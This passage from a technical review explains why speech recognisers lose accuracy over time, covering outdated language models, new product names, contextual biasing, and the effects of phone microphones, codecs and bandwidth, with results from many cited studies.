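Chelba and colleagues were cautious about this. The two models had different word lists as well as different training text, which makes their perplexities harder to compare. They also thought the whole difference might arise because a model that looks at only two previous words has too little capacity to benefit from so much text. They proposed a cleaner experiment that would train each model on the same amount of text from a different period.

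Limited capacity is a good explanation for why extra text fails to help, but it is less clear why it would make predictions worse if the old queries resembled the new ones. Schalkwyk (2013) later stated more firmly in *Empirical Exploration of Language Modeling for the google.com Query Stream* that the queries change over time, and that adding old data eventually helps little and may do slight harm.

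Even so, the effect on the live service was probably small, because the differences in perplexity and WER became insignificant after pruning. The experiment is therefore evidence that typed queries had changed, but not that a live recogniser had lost accuracy.

Geography had a much larger effect. A model trained on American queries had a perplexity of 234 on British queries, compared with 110 for a model trained on British queries. The out-of-vocabulary rate was 1.3% with the American word list and 0.7% with the British one. The British model did better even though it had only about a quarter as much training text. A company that opens its service in a new country may therefore see a bigger change in the words people use than it would over several months at home.

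Google researchers later studied the word list on its own and found that a list of 2 to 2.5 million words from one week of queries left out about 1% of the words people used. Neither the list's age nor the length of the period it covered significantly affected that rate. The list's size had more effect, especially for people with unusual vocabularies. The smaller list kept the rate at 1% for 90% of users, but achieving the same rate for 95% of users took about 10 million words.

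This finding is compatible with stale language models, because the two measures depend on different things. Suppose people use each word w with frequency p(w), and a simple language model that ignores context gives it probability q(w). Then

out-of-vocabulary rate = the sum of p(w) over all words missing from the list

log(perplexity) = −the sum of p(w) × log q(w) over all words on the list

(The second formula leaves out the tiny share of words missing from the vocabulary.) If a word already in the vocabulary suddenly becomes a hundred times as common, the out-of-vocabulary rate barely changes, but perplexity can rise because p has changed and q has not.

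When news reports called a January 2015 snowstorm winter storm Juno, Google's recogniser often wrote "winter storm Juneau", using the name of Alaska's capital. Engineers could fix the error by changing probabilities alone, so "Juno" must already have been on the word list. If the old language model gave "Juneau" a probability of 1 in 2,000 after "winter storm" and "Juno" 1 in 100,000 (made-up numbers), it would favour the wrong word by 50 to 1. The acoustic model couldn't correct this because the two words sound almost the same.

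The out-of-vocabulary rate is also an average over all words. If one word in 100,000 is "Kestrio", leaving it off the word list adds only 0.001 percentage points to the rate, but a traditional recogniser will then get the car's name wrong every time a caller says it.

### Accuracy on new and rare names

Van Gysel, Tsagkias and colleagues at Apple studied this problem in *Predicting Entity Popularity to Improve Spoken Entity Recognition by Virtual Assistants* (2020). In a sample of American voice-assistant queries, 5,583 of 126,399 names (4.4%) at least tripled in frequency from one week to the next in the summer of 2019. Some of those jumps were probably chance, since a name with one query in the sample needs only two more to triple.

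Recognition accuracy was 20% worse for names whose frequency tripled between June and July than for popular names in the same months. That comparison mixes novelty with rarity, because a name can triple in frequency and still be much rarer than a popular one. Van Gysel and colleagues concentrated on names that the recogniser could already transcribe correctly in a longer sentence. For example, it transcribed "what is borrelia" correctly but wrote "gorilla" when someone said only "borrelia" (a type of bacterium).

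End-to-end recognisers have no word list to update, but they still make far more errors on unfamiliar words. Wang, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Words from Unlabeled Test Data in Automatic Speech Recognition*, used LibriSpeech's audiobooks to test a network that outputs letters. Its character error rate (the WER formula applied to letters) was 0.52% over the whole cleaner test set, but 18.05% on recurring words absent from the transcribed training recordings.

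The network has to choose among spellings that sound alike, and it has no examples of sentences containing a new word. Adding an outside language model can increase errors on new words. When Wang and colleagues added any one of three language models, the character error rate on unseen words in LibriSpeech's harder test set rose from 17.77% to between 20.16% and 21.04%. The language models were better at predicting familiar words, so they could replace a correct but unfamiliar spelling with a familiar one. Rare words in audiobooks are only a stand-in for the names of new products, but the mechanism should be the same.

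Current systems also get product names wrong. *KeyASRBench* tested seven recognisers on podcasts and technical discussions, and counted an error whenever a selected name or term was missing from the transcript or appeared too many times. In English, WER was between 5.95% and 8.88%, while the error rate on these phrases was between 7.51% and 22.20%. Three of the systems wrote "Cloud Code" for the programming tool Claude Code. One of them made no other mistake in the sentence, so its WER there was 1.69%.

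Part of that gap arises because a two-word phrase is wrong if either word is, so a recogniser that gets 6% of words wrong at random would get about 12% of two-word phrases wrong. The test also deliberately favoured clips that three of the recognisers had done badly on. On a small control set chosen without looking at any recogniser's errors, the phrase error rate was still 10.65–27.31% across English and Chinese.

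Customers who choose a product by WER can also pick the wrong one. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest English WER in the test, at 5.95%, compared with 6.27% for StepAudio 3. But it got 14.87% of the selected phrases wrong, compared with 7.51% for StepAudio 3.

Street names that have existed for decades can be as hard to recognise as new names. For *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026), 78 people said "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names. Fifteen recognisers got 44% of the names wrong on average, even though alternative spellings with the same sound counted as correct. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026) gives 39% for the same study. Both averages include some small, old models. Whisper's large model got 27% of the names wrong and had a word error rate of 14%.

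Common names in clear audio are much less of a problem. Mansoor and colleagues tested dictation with names such as Maria and Notion. On quiet English recordings, none of the recognisers was clearly worse on names than on other words. Most of the gap they found came from whispered messages and recordings with a fan running.

### Refreshing the language model

The most direct way to fix stale probabilities is to replace the language model with a newer one. When Google did this for Voice Search, recognition improved on live speech but not on the fixed test set. But rebuilding a large model takes time, and a storm or a product launch can change people's queries overnight.

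Hall, Cho and colleagues (2015), in *Composition-based on-the-fly rescoring for salient n-gram biasing*, kept Google's main language model and added a small "recency" model that they replaced every day. A program picked out search queries that had recently become more common, trained the small model on them and stored the beginnings of each query, such as "storm", "storm in", "storm in new" and "storm in new york". When a possible transcript matched one of these beginnings, the recogniser combined the probabilities from the two models.

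With equal weights, the combined probability of a word is

P(combined) = √(P(main) × P(recent))

If the main model gives "Juno" a probability of 1 in a million and the recency model gives it 1 in 100, the combined probability is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the main model's. As a safeguard, the recogniser used the combined value only when it was higher than the main model's, so the recency model could never make a word less likely.

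Hall and colleagues tested this on human-transcribed queries from February to April 2014.

| | WER on fast-rising queries | WER on general voice search |
|---|---|---|
| Main model only | 17.6% | 12.4% |
| With recency model | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| With recency model, without the safeguard | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| Recency model merged into the main model beforehand | 15.8% | 12.4% |

The safeguard prevented a loss of more than two points on general queries. Merging the models beforehand worked slightly better than combining them during recognition, but it takes too long for information that changes with every user or query.

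The general sample covered the same three months, so it presumably contained fast-rising queries at their normal rate. WER on that sample still did not improve, so even a recent test set can miss a gain on a small share of queries.

Google could find new names in its search queries because millions of people type them there, often around the time that others start saying them. Few companies have a comparable source. A dealership would have to look for new words in its own emails, web chats or sales records, which contain much less text.

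### Word classes with replaceable lists

Engineers can also prepare a language model for names that don't exist yet. They replace every car model in the training text with a placeholder, MODEL, so that "book a tahoe service" becomes "book a MODEL service". The language model learns where a car model is likely to occur, and a separate list supplies the names. In the dealership's case,

P("tahoe" after "book a") = P(MODEL after "book a") × P("tahoe" given MODEL)

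Suppose the language model gives the placeholder MODEL a probability of 10% after "book a", and the list contains 20 equally likely names, so each has a probability of 0.5%. When the manufacturer launches the Kestrio, the engineers add it as the 21st name, and it immediately gets a probability of 0.48%, the same as each of the older cars. A traditional recogniser also needs a pronunciation for the new name. In 2018, Hahm and colleagues listed this technique as one of Marchex's next steps.

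At Apple, Van Gysel and colleagues used a placeholder for queries that consist only of a name. Their system could handle about 10,000 extra names before it risked slowing down, so they had to choose which ones to list. They trained a program to use three weeks of query counts to predict which names would triple in frequency the following week. They also removed names the recogniser already got right.

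Listing 5,000 names cut WER on the names that did become popular from 14.67% to 11.74%, and listing 10,000 was hardly any better. Listing the previous week's most popular names instead gave a WER of 14.95%, slightly worse than using no list, because most of those names were long-standing favourites. The harm on a general sample of real queries was negligible. However, the main gain was measured on synthesised speech. The method also relied on the assistant's own query logs, so it could not find a name that the recogniser never got right.

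Neural language models need a more elaborate version of the same idea. In *Towards Continual Entity Learning in Language Models for Conversational Agents*, Gadde and Bulyko (2021) at Amazon trained separate small models on catalogues of songs, places, shopping items and other names. Another network set the weight of each catalogue model at each word. Engineers could then retrain a catalogue model without changing the main model.

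The main language model's perplexity was about 2.2 times as high on requests with new names as on requests with familiar ones. The catalogue models lowered it by 5.6% even before they contained the new names, and by 14.4% after an update added them. Retraining the main model on full sentences with the new names worked better still. Gadde and Bulyko reported only perplexity, so it is unclear how many recognition errors the catalogues would prevent.

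A list of names doesn't help much when people start using a service for something new. *Scalable language model adaptation for spoken dialogue systems* (2018) adjusts a voice assistant's language model for each new application, while requiring that accuracy on existing requests not get worse. WER rose slightly as the number of applications grew to 12, but the increase was not significant.

### Supplying names at recognition time

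The most flexible remedy is contextual biasing, which means giving the recogniser a list of likely names along with the audio. The list can be different for every call, so a bank could supply the caller's name and a clinic could supply the names of its doctors.

One version, often called boosting, raises the score of any possible transcript that contains a listed word. Suppose a caller on a muffled line asks the dealership about a car called the Tahoe, and the recogniser gives "taco" a probability of 60% and "tahoe" 15%. If the dealership's list multiplies the score for "tahoe" by five, that score rises to 75, above the 60 for "taco", and the recogniser gets the word right. Another caller asks about the taco truck at the dealership's open day, and the recogniser gives "taco" 80% and "tahoe" 10%. A factor of five still leaves "taco" ahead, by 80 to 50. A factor of ten would put "tahoe" ahead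 in both calls, making the second transcript wrong.

The other version puts the names in a text prompt, which many recognisers built on large language models accept.

Both can greatly reduce errors on listed names. *Peeking Into The Future For Contextual Biasing* (2025) changes how the network scores listed names and reports up to 50.34% fewer errors on listed words in LibriSpeech. *CLAR* (2026) searches a list of 400 names for those that match the audio and puts only the matches into the prompt. On Mandarin sentences containing names, this cut the error rate on listed words from 12.92% to 2.78%. The rate was 2.34% when the prompt contained exactly the right names, so the search step added only 0.44 percentage points.

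Searching first matters because a large number of names in the prompt can severely degrade the transcript, according to *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026). With the list filtered, its recogniser's error rate on unlisted words stayed at 0.97% on one Mandarin test and fell slightly on another. Kong, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning*, also shorten the list first, then train the recogniser with rewards for accuracy on both the names and the rest of the sentence.

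Many of these tests use artificial lists, such as rare words from an audiobook plus random extras. Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Earnings-22*, built a more realistic test from company earnings calls. They cut out 15-second clips that mention people, companies or products, and gave six recognisers either the names in the clip or all the names from the call. Both lists improved every system's score on names, but the longer one generally worked less well, mainly because systems inserted listed names that nobody had said in the clip.

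In one clip, a speaker greets a man called Johan. A system that uses boosting wrote "Yoran" without a list, but with the list it wrote "Julien", the name of another person on the call. The second error is probably worse for a reader because "Julien", unlike "Yoran", doesn't look like a mistake.

Prompts sometimes caused stranger failures. The open version of Whisper repeatedly wrote the company name "Sify" and dropped most of the sentence. OpenAI's commercial version left out a sentence that contained the listed names, and in another clip it switched from English to Swedish. Lists of names raised its overall WER, even though its score on names improved.

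Results on everyday recordings are also mixed. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, used about 10.6 hours of interviews from Alaska, recorded on cassette in the 1970s and 1980s. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis code in advance, then gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe the speakers' names, a short biography and 34 local terms. The median change in WER was 0.6 points for the worse, with an interval from −1.1 to +1.0, and repeat runs of the same recordings varied by more than that. The prompts slightly improved accuracy on complete listed phrases.

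That improvement was too small to change the overall WER noticeably. The effect can be far larger where listed terms make up much of the speech. Cochran and colleagues cite an earlier air-traffic control test in which prompts roughly halved the WER of two Whisper models.

Even a perfect list of names doesn't make a recogniser reliable. When Zhou and colleagues put all 29 street names into the prompt, the models that accept prompts still averaged only 76% accuracy. They also tried further training on fewer than 1,000 synthetic recordings of the street names, spoken by cloned voices from other languages. This improved results by nearly 60% for people whose main language was not English, although the paper calls the figure a gain in accuracy in one place and a reduction in errors in another.

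Someone also has to supply the new names. Huber and Waibel (2024), in *Continuously Learning New Words in Automatic Speech Recognition*, took them from lecture slides, and their system eventually recognised more than 80% of the new words that came up often. A call centre has no slides to draw on, and although it can list its own products, callers also mention competitors, local businesses and nicknames that appear in no catalogue.

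A fixed test set can even make a useful list look harmful. On recordings from before the launch, a "Kestrio" entry can't correct any errors, but every "Kestrio" that the recogniser inserts by mistake raises the WER.

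## How do phones, networks and codecs change the sound that arrives?

The recogniser can receive different audio even when the dealership's callers keep saying "book a chevy tahoe service" in the same voices. Their speech passes through a microphone, clean-up software, at least one codec and one or more networks before reaching the recogniser. Each of these can remove detail that the recogniser uses, and can change without anyone telling the dealership.

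### Microphones and noise suppression

Every microphone picks up some frequencies more strongly than others, so a new headset changes the tone of a voice. Recognisers may cope with this fairly well. In *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions*, Buccoli, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated 113 microphone designs in three cars, each idling, in city traffic or on a highway, and ran the smallest Whisper model on the resulting audio. Microphone design had no significant effect on WER, but road noise did. The test used only 20 sentences, which Whisper's training data may have contained. The simulated microphones also weakened high frequencies gradually, whereas a phone line removes them.

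The software that processes the microphone's signal can do more damage. Computers often suppress background noise by default before an app receives the audio. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of processing helps. They work for EkaCare, an Indian health-software company, and one of the four recognisers they tested was their own. They took 500 mock medical consultations and added random hiss, hospital noise, or short bursts such as door slams, each at three levels. They then transcribed every recording with and without a noise suppressor called MetricGAN+.

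Noise suppression raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. With loud hospital noise, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. Even on the original recordings, with no added noise, suppression raised the error rate by between 1.3 and 3.2 points.

MetricGAN+ is designed to improve scores that predict how good speech sounds to people. Speech can sound cleaner to a person and still lose cues that a recogniser relies on. The study tested one suppressor on artificially noisy recordings, so it can't show how much the software in a particular phone harms recognition. But it makes it plausible that an update with stronger noise suppression could make speech sound better to callers while lowering recognition accuracy.

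### Why "s" and "f" sound alike on the phone

The phone then samples the signal. A tone needs at least two samples per cycle, roughly one for the peak and one for the trough, so 8,000 samples a second (8 kHz) can represent frequencies only up to 4,000 Hz. Higher tones would not simply disappear. At this rate, a 5,000 Hz tone produces exactly the same samples as a 3,000 Hz tone:

cos(2π × 5000 × n / 8000) = cos(2π × 3000 × n / 8000), for every sample number n

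The two angles add up to 2πn, a whole number of turns, so their cosines are equal. To avoid these false tones, equipment filters out everything above 4,000 Hz before sampling. Traditional phone lines typically pass only 300 to 3,400 Hz.

Vowels remain clear because the frequencies that distinguish them are mostly below 3,400 Hz. The consonant "s" is a hiss that is usually strongest above 4,000 Hz, and "f" is a weaker hiss spread over a wide range. Without the frequencies above 3,400 Hz, both become a faint noise, which is why people spell names over the phone with "S for sugar". A recogniser can often work out the right word from the surrounding words, but this doesn't help when a dealership's customer reads out a number plate, because an S is about as likely as an F.

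Converting the audio back to a higher sampling rate doesn't restore the high frequencies the filter removed, though neural networks can generate plausible replacements. In *Factors affecting ASR performance*, Basu, K J and colleagues (2026) reduced Hindi recordings to 8 kHz or 4 kHz sampling, then converted them back to 16 kHz with either ordinary interpolation or one of two networks, VoiceFixer and AudioSR. The networks' output sounded better to people, but the recognisers made more errors on it.

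### From μ-law to speech models

Digital phone lines in North America and Japan compress each sample to 8 bits using a method called μ-law. Most other countries use a close relative, A-law. If x is the sample's height on a scale from −1 to 1, μ-law first calculates

F(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + 255 × |x|) / ln(256)

and then rounds the result to one of about 127 steps on either side of zero. For a quiet sample of 0.01, F is ln(3.55) / ln(256) = 0.228. Multiplied by 127, this gives 29.0, so the line sends step 29, and the far end converts it back to 0.00999. With evenly spaced steps, 0.01 would round to step 1 and come back as 0.0079, an error of 21%. A loud sample of 0.5 becomes step 111 and comes back as 0.495.

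The steps are therefore small for quiet sounds such as "f" and large for loud vowels, where an error of the same size matters less. When Basu and colleagues rounded Hindi recordings to evenly spaced steps instead, WER stayed stable at 10 or 12 bits per sample but rose sharply at 8.

μ-law needs 64,000 bits a second, too many for a busy mobile network. AMR, a common codec for mobile calls, uses between 4,750 and 12,200. It saves bits by describing how a voice could have produced the sound. Each sample is predicted from the previous ten:

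x(n) = a₁ × x(n−1) + … + a₁₀ × x(n−10) + e(n)

The weights a₁ to a₁₀ act like the shape of the speaker's throat and mouth, and e(n) is the buzz or hiss that passes through them. Every 20 milliseconds the phone sends a description of both in at most 244 bits, compared with 1,280 for μ-law. The method works less well on sound that one voice could not have made, such as music or two people talking at once. AMR also lowers its bit rate when the radio connection is poor, so the sound can change during a call.

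Wideband calling, often sold as HD Voice, uses a version of AMR that samples at 16 kHz and passes frequencies up to about 7 kHz. Opus, common in internet calls, combines a speech model for low bit rates with a more general method for high ones. Bluetooth's SBC splits the sound into frequency bands and gives more bits to the bands that need them, without using a speech model. Many older Bluetooth headsets fall back to 8 kHz sampling during calls, while newer ones use a variant of SBC at 16 kHz.

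Bit rate is a poor guide to how much a codec hurts recognition. *ufakzeka-kulak* (2026) describes a small Turkish recogniser and scores it on compressed copies of three test sets.

| Simulated channel | Bits per second | FLEURS | Common Voice | Real-TurnTurk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low rate | 6,000 | +5.2 points | +7.5 points | +8.0 points |
| Opus, higher rate | 12,000 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
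| Telephone band with A-law | 64,000 | +3.7 | +4.9 | +3.8 |

The telephone line used more than five times as many bits as the better Opus setting but added several times as many errors, probably because Opus can keep frequencies above 4,000 Hz at 12,000 bits a second.

Researchers disagree on whether the missing frequencies or the compression does more harm. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) tested a model that marks where each word starts and stops. Its average timing error was 10.4 milliseconds on clean recordings and 16.5 to 17.8 milliseconds with each of six telephone codecs. Removing the high frequencies without any codec added 6.1 milliseconds, nearly all of the increase. Basu and colleagues found the reverse for Hindi words. WER changed little when they cut everything above 3,400 Hz, but rose consistently when they also applied GSM, the codec of early mobile phones. They conclude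 that limited bandwidth is the most critical factor, but their results fit compression better.

Both findings may be right, because they concern different tasks. A recogniser can use context to infer a word without a clear "s", but context is little help in finding exactly when the "s" ended.

### Lost packets and repeated encoding

Networks send encoded speech in packets, each often holding 20 milliseconds of sound. When a packet is lost, the receiving equipment usually repeats the last sound and fades it out. One lost packet hardly matters, but ten in a row remove 200 milliseconds, which is most of an average word.

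Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025) emulated a damaged radio link in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*. A synthetic voice read out New Jersey number plates in the "Alfa, Bravo" alphabet. The researchers encoded the speech with either wideband AMR or P.25, a codec for emergency-service radios, and corrupted bits in bursts of increasing length. Whisper made fewer mistakes with P.25 at the two mildest settings and with wideband AMR at all the harsher ones. The 29 human listeners did better with wideband AMR at every setting. Choosing a codec by listening test would therefore have led to more Whisper errors on a good connection.

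A single call can also go through several codecs. A customer's Bluetooth headset encodes the voice with a variant of SBC, the phone decodes it and re-encodes it with wideband AMR, and the dealership's phone system may convert that to μ-law and store the recording as an MP3. Each codec encodes the previous one's distortions along with the speech. Frequencies lost at one link aren't restored later, so the link with the narrowest bandwidth limits the frequency range of the whole call.

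This can make upgrades abrupt. Thousands of customers might buy wideband phones over several years without changing the dealership's recordings, because the dealership's line still cuts off everything above 4,000 Hz. If its phone company then replaces that line over a weekend, all those customers sound different on Monday. A call centre that gives every agent a new headset, or a mobile operator that closes its 3G network, can cause a similarly sudden change.

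### When clearer sound raises the error rate

After an upgrade from narrowband to wideband calls, the callers' "s" and "f" are easier to tell apart, but a recogniser trained on narrowband calls may do much worse. If all of its training calls were sampled at 8 kHz, they contained practically no energy above 4 kHz, so the recogniser was never trained to interpret the energy that wideband speech adds there.

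Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Domain-Invariant Speech Recognition via Large Scale Training*, measured an extreme case at Google. They trained an acoustic model only on call-centre recordings at 8 kHz and tested it on dictation. WER was 24.1% when they reduced the dictation to 8 kHz, but 97.8% on the same recordings at the original, clearer 16 kHz.

Engineers can easily fix this by converting incoming audio back to 8 kHz, but only if they know the audio has changed. A fixed test set of old narrowband calls would give the same WER before and after the upgrade.

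Hardly any published work follows a live recogniser through a change in phones, networks or codecs. Strope and colleagues found that an older acoustic model fit Google's live audio less well over 14 months, but did not establish whether new phones were the cause. Amazon has studied device change for wake-word detectors, which listen only for a word such as "Alexa". Most codec experiments, including Google's in 2018, encode and decode existing recordings on a computer. They measure a codec's effect on accuracy, but not how often the codecs on live calls change.

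### Training on many kinds of audio

Narayanan and colleagues wanted one acoustic model that would work for all of Google's English speech products. They pooled about 162,000 hours of recordings: 117,000 from YouTube, 18,000 of dictation, 16,000 of voice search, 8,000 from Google Home speakers, and about 1,000 each from call centres and other searches. During training, they downsampled a random half of the recordings to 8 kHz. In some experiments they also added simulated noise, or randomly assigned each recording to MP3 or AAC (a successor to MP3), each at one of three bit rates, or to no codec. The language model stayed the same, so differences in WER came from the acoustic model.

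The codec training was first tested on a subset of the data, using voice-search recordings. A star marks settings that did not occur in training.

| Audio | WER without codec training | WER with codec training |
|---|---|---|
| No codec | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| MP3, 23 kbps | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| MP3, 64 kbps* | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| AAC, 23 kbps | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| AAC, 64 kbps | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Opus, 24 kbps* | 10.8% | 10.2% |
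| SBC* | 10.7% | 10.2% |

For MP3 at 23 kbps (23,000 bits a second), codec training reduced the WER added by compression from 3.1 points to 0.6. The results for Opus and SBC are only weak evidence that the benefit carries over to unfamiliar codecs. WER fell by 0.6 points for Opus and 0.5 for SBC, but it also fell by 0.5 on audio with no codec, and neither codec had done much harm before codec training. With AAC at 23 kbps, which was included in training, compression added 1.3 points before codec training and 1.4 after.

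Google then compared models trained on one kind of recording with a model trained on all 162,000 hours. None of the models in this table had noise or codecs added in training.

| Test recordings | Search and dictation model | Call-centre model | YouTube model | Multidomain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search, 16 kHz | 10.5% | 98.6% | 16.3% | 10.2% |
| Dictation, 16 kHz | 7.7% | 97.8% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
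| Dictation, 8 kHz | 8.2% | 24.1% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Call centre, 8 kHz | 25.4% | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| YouTube, 16 kHz | 54.9% | 97.2% | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Telephony, 8 kHz | 31.4% | 27.8% | 24.2% | 20.9% |

The multidomain model matched or beat the specialised models everywhere except on YouTube, where it was 0.4 points behind. It also did best on the telephony set, a collection of phone conversations unlike anything in its training data. The YouTube model beat the call-centre model on those conversations, so variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than a close match. Variety can't explain the whole difference, though, because the YouTube model also had over a hundred times as much training data.

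Adding simulated codecs to this larger model's training mostly hurt accuracy. WER fell from 13.5% to 11.1% on MP3 at 23 kbps, but it rose from 16.4% to 17.6% on call-centre speech and from 20.9% to 22.8% on the telephony set. Simulated noise had similar side effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspected that the uneven mix of training data was the cause. More simulated distortion doesn't necessarily make a recogniser more reliable on real calls.

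The last experiment is the most useful for a company whose audio has already changed. The researchers trained the existing models further on different amounts of transcribed telephony speech.

| Added telephony speech | WER, starting from multidomain model | WER, starting from search and dictation model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 31.4% |
| 10 hours | 13.2% | 16.3% |
| 30 hours | 12.2% | 14.6% |
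| 100 hours | 11.3% | 13.0% |
| 700 hours | 10.1% | 10.9% |

The multidomain model needed only ten hours to match the 13.5% WER of a new model trained on the 700 hours alone. The extra training made it worse at other kinds of speech, though the researchers say that mixing the telephony recordings into the original training data prevented this. The telephony speech was also more conversational than the call-centre recordings, so the ten hours covered a change in both sound and speaking style. Adapting to a new codec alone might take less.

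Later work suggests that training on simulated phone calls helps less on real calls than on simulated ones. *Where Words Begin and End* passed half of its training clips through a simulated telephone channel. Timing errors then fell by 4.6 milliseconds on the codecs used in training and by 4.0 on two other codecs, but by only 1.3 on Switchboard's real telephone recordings.

### Current recognisers on telephone audio

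The best commercial systems now handle clear English phone calls well. *mu-bench* (Li and Ray, 2026) tested six of them on 250 calls in five languages, all sampled at 8 kHz. Callers used their own phones to speak to an AI banking agent while playing fictional customers. An utterance counted as wrong if the transcript changed its meaning or misspelled any part of a requested detail, such as a name or code. Given complete recordings, the systems got 2.8–5.8% of English utterances wrong and 31–53% of Mandarin ones. Much of the difference arises because callers were giving requested details in about half of the Mandarin utterances and 29% of the English ones.

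Across all five languages, the systems made fewer word errors when callers gave details such as codes and spelled names than in the rest of the speech (15.0% against 18.7%), but they got a larger share of those utterances wrong (28.6% against 17.0%). A blurred "s" or "f" would do the most harm in codes and spelled names. But Li and Ray had no wideband recordings of the same calls, so nobody can tell how many errors came from the phone line.

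They also found that small changes to the audio can alter many transcripts without making them worse overall. Adding one or three seconds of silence to the start of an utterance changed 18% to 38% of transcripts, depending on the system, but moved the error rate by at most 2.1 points.

Real customer calls in India were much harder to transcribe. *Responsible ASR* (Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 8 kHz customer-support calls in Hindi and Indian English. Whisper's large model had a WER of 28.7% in English and 49.2% in Hindi, compared with 27.2% and 36.9% for Google's telephone model. Training NVIDIA's open NeMo models on 50 hours of transcribed calls in each language cut WER from 29.5% to 15.2% in English and from 44.4% to 23.3% in Hindi.

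Godambe and colleagues blame the poor initial results mainly on training with wideband, read speech. That probably contributed, but the 50 hours of calls also taught the models the accents, topics and phrases of the company's callers. Without wideband versions of the same calls, we can't separate the effect of the phone line from the other factors. Both this study and Li and Ray's used real phone audio, but neither followed it over time.

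A matched comparison of clean and phone-quality speech requires simulation. In *TeleASR-Amharic*, Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026) recorded eight Amharic speakers acting out support calls in a studio, because real calls were too sensitive to publish. They then degraded the recordings to resemble calls on Ethiopia's phone network.

| Condition | Ethio-ASR-Amharic | OmniASR-LLM-7B |
|---|---|---|
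| Clean studio recording | 40.6% | 31.6% |
| Simulated 4G call | 49.3% | 84.3% |

The model that was better on clean speech became far worse on the simulated call, so anyone choosing a model for such calls by testing on clean recordings would have picked the wrong one. Ethio-ASR-Amharic had a word error rate (WER) of 79.4% on a simulated 2G call with gaps of up to 200 milliseconds. The paper's summary reports that WER rose from 23% to 79%, but the 23% comes from a different set of read speech, and WER roughly doubled on the same recordings.

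The simulated 4G call also removes everything above 3,500 Hz and adds noise and mains hum. Real wideband 4G calls pass frequencies up to about 7,000 Hz, so the simulation may be too harsh. Basu and colleagues simulated 4G for Hindi without the 3,500 Hz cut-off or the noise, and WER stayed close to the original.

### Neural codecs

Neural codecs replace the hand-designed speech model with trained networks. One network turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers. The codec finds the closest match in a stored table, then the closest match in a second table to whatever the first one missed, and so on. It sends only the positions of these matches, and a second network rebuilds the sound. The bit rate is

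bits per second = stretches per second × number of tables × log₂(entries per table)

A codec that splits speech into 75 stretches a second and represents each stretch by one entry from each of 8 tables uses 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits a second, since it takes 10 bits to identify one of the 1,024 entries in a table. Researchers also use these table positions to feed speech into large language models.

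Codecs do little damage to the recognition of clear audiobooks except at very low bitrates. In *Codec-SUPERB*, Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on LibriSpeech recordings passed through EnCodec, a neural codec. WER was 2.96% without the codec, 3.17% at 24 kbps, 3.49% at 6 kbps, 4.34% at 3 kbps and 9.21% at 1.5 kbps.

Background noise degrades the sound further and can change which codec works best. Tseng and Harwath (2025), in *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs*, found that DAC, another neural codec, handled noise best when each codec ran at its highest bitrate. At 3 kbps, EnCodec did better in most conditions. All five codecs tested weakened sound above 2,000 Hz, two of them abruptly, which could again remove "s"-like sounds.

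Okocha and Grant (2026), in *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, tested seven neural codecs on three collections of African speech. They tested recognition on 49 recordings of conversations in African-accented English, on which Whisper had a WER of 17.3% before compression. DAC raised the WER to between 28.3% and 29.7%, EnCodec to between 29.4% and 37.3%, and SemantiCodec at 0.31 kbps to 76.2%.

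These increases may overstate the effect of compression. DAC's WER was about the same at 8, 16 and 24 kbps, and the other good codecs also stopped improving at around 29%. Compression should do less harm as the bit rate rises, so some other step in the processing may have added errors to all of them. Okocha and Grant report a WER of 21.2% for DAC at 8 kbps in a second experiment, compared with 29.7% in the first, although both used the same recogniser and the same number of recordings from that collection. They don't explain the difference. With another recogniser, Parakeet, DAC raised WER by only about one point. They tested only African speech, so the results don't show that codecs harm it more than other speech.

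The ranking of codecs is probably more reliable than the exact rates, and Okocha and Grant used it to check which audio-quality scores track recognition errors. A perfect quality score would correlate at −1 with WER, because higher quality should mean fewer errors. For pitch error, the ideal correlation is +1.

| Score | What it estimates | Needs the original audio? | Correlation with WER |
|---|---|---|---|
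| UTMOS | Listeners' ratings | No | −0.26 |
| NISQA | Listeners' ratings | No | −0.43 |
| STOI | Intelligibility | Yes | −0.72 |
| ViSQOL | Similarity to the original | Yes | −0.74 |
| F0-RMSE | Error in pitch | Yes | +0.85 |

The pitch figure comes from 23 codec settings and the others from 30, so its lead over ViSQOL and STOI may not mean much. The gap between these three and the predicted ratings is more important. One setting of the WavTokenizer codec ranked first on NISQA but 28th on WER, with a WER of 68.5%.

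The three scores that tracked errors well all compare the compressed audio with the original. A dealership receives only the compressed audio, so it can't calculate any of them on live calls. It could calculate NISQA and UTMOS, but a good score on either wouldn't show that its recogniser was still transcribing accurately.

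## Can a fall in accuracy be detected without transcripts?

Nobody types out the dealership's calls, but the company has the audio, the machine transcripts and the recogniser's confidence scores. It can use them to look for a change in the speech it receives, or to estimate how many errors the recogniser is making. Finding a change is easier, but a change doesn't always cause more errors, and errors can rise without a detectable change in the speech.

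### Changed speech without more errors, and the reverse

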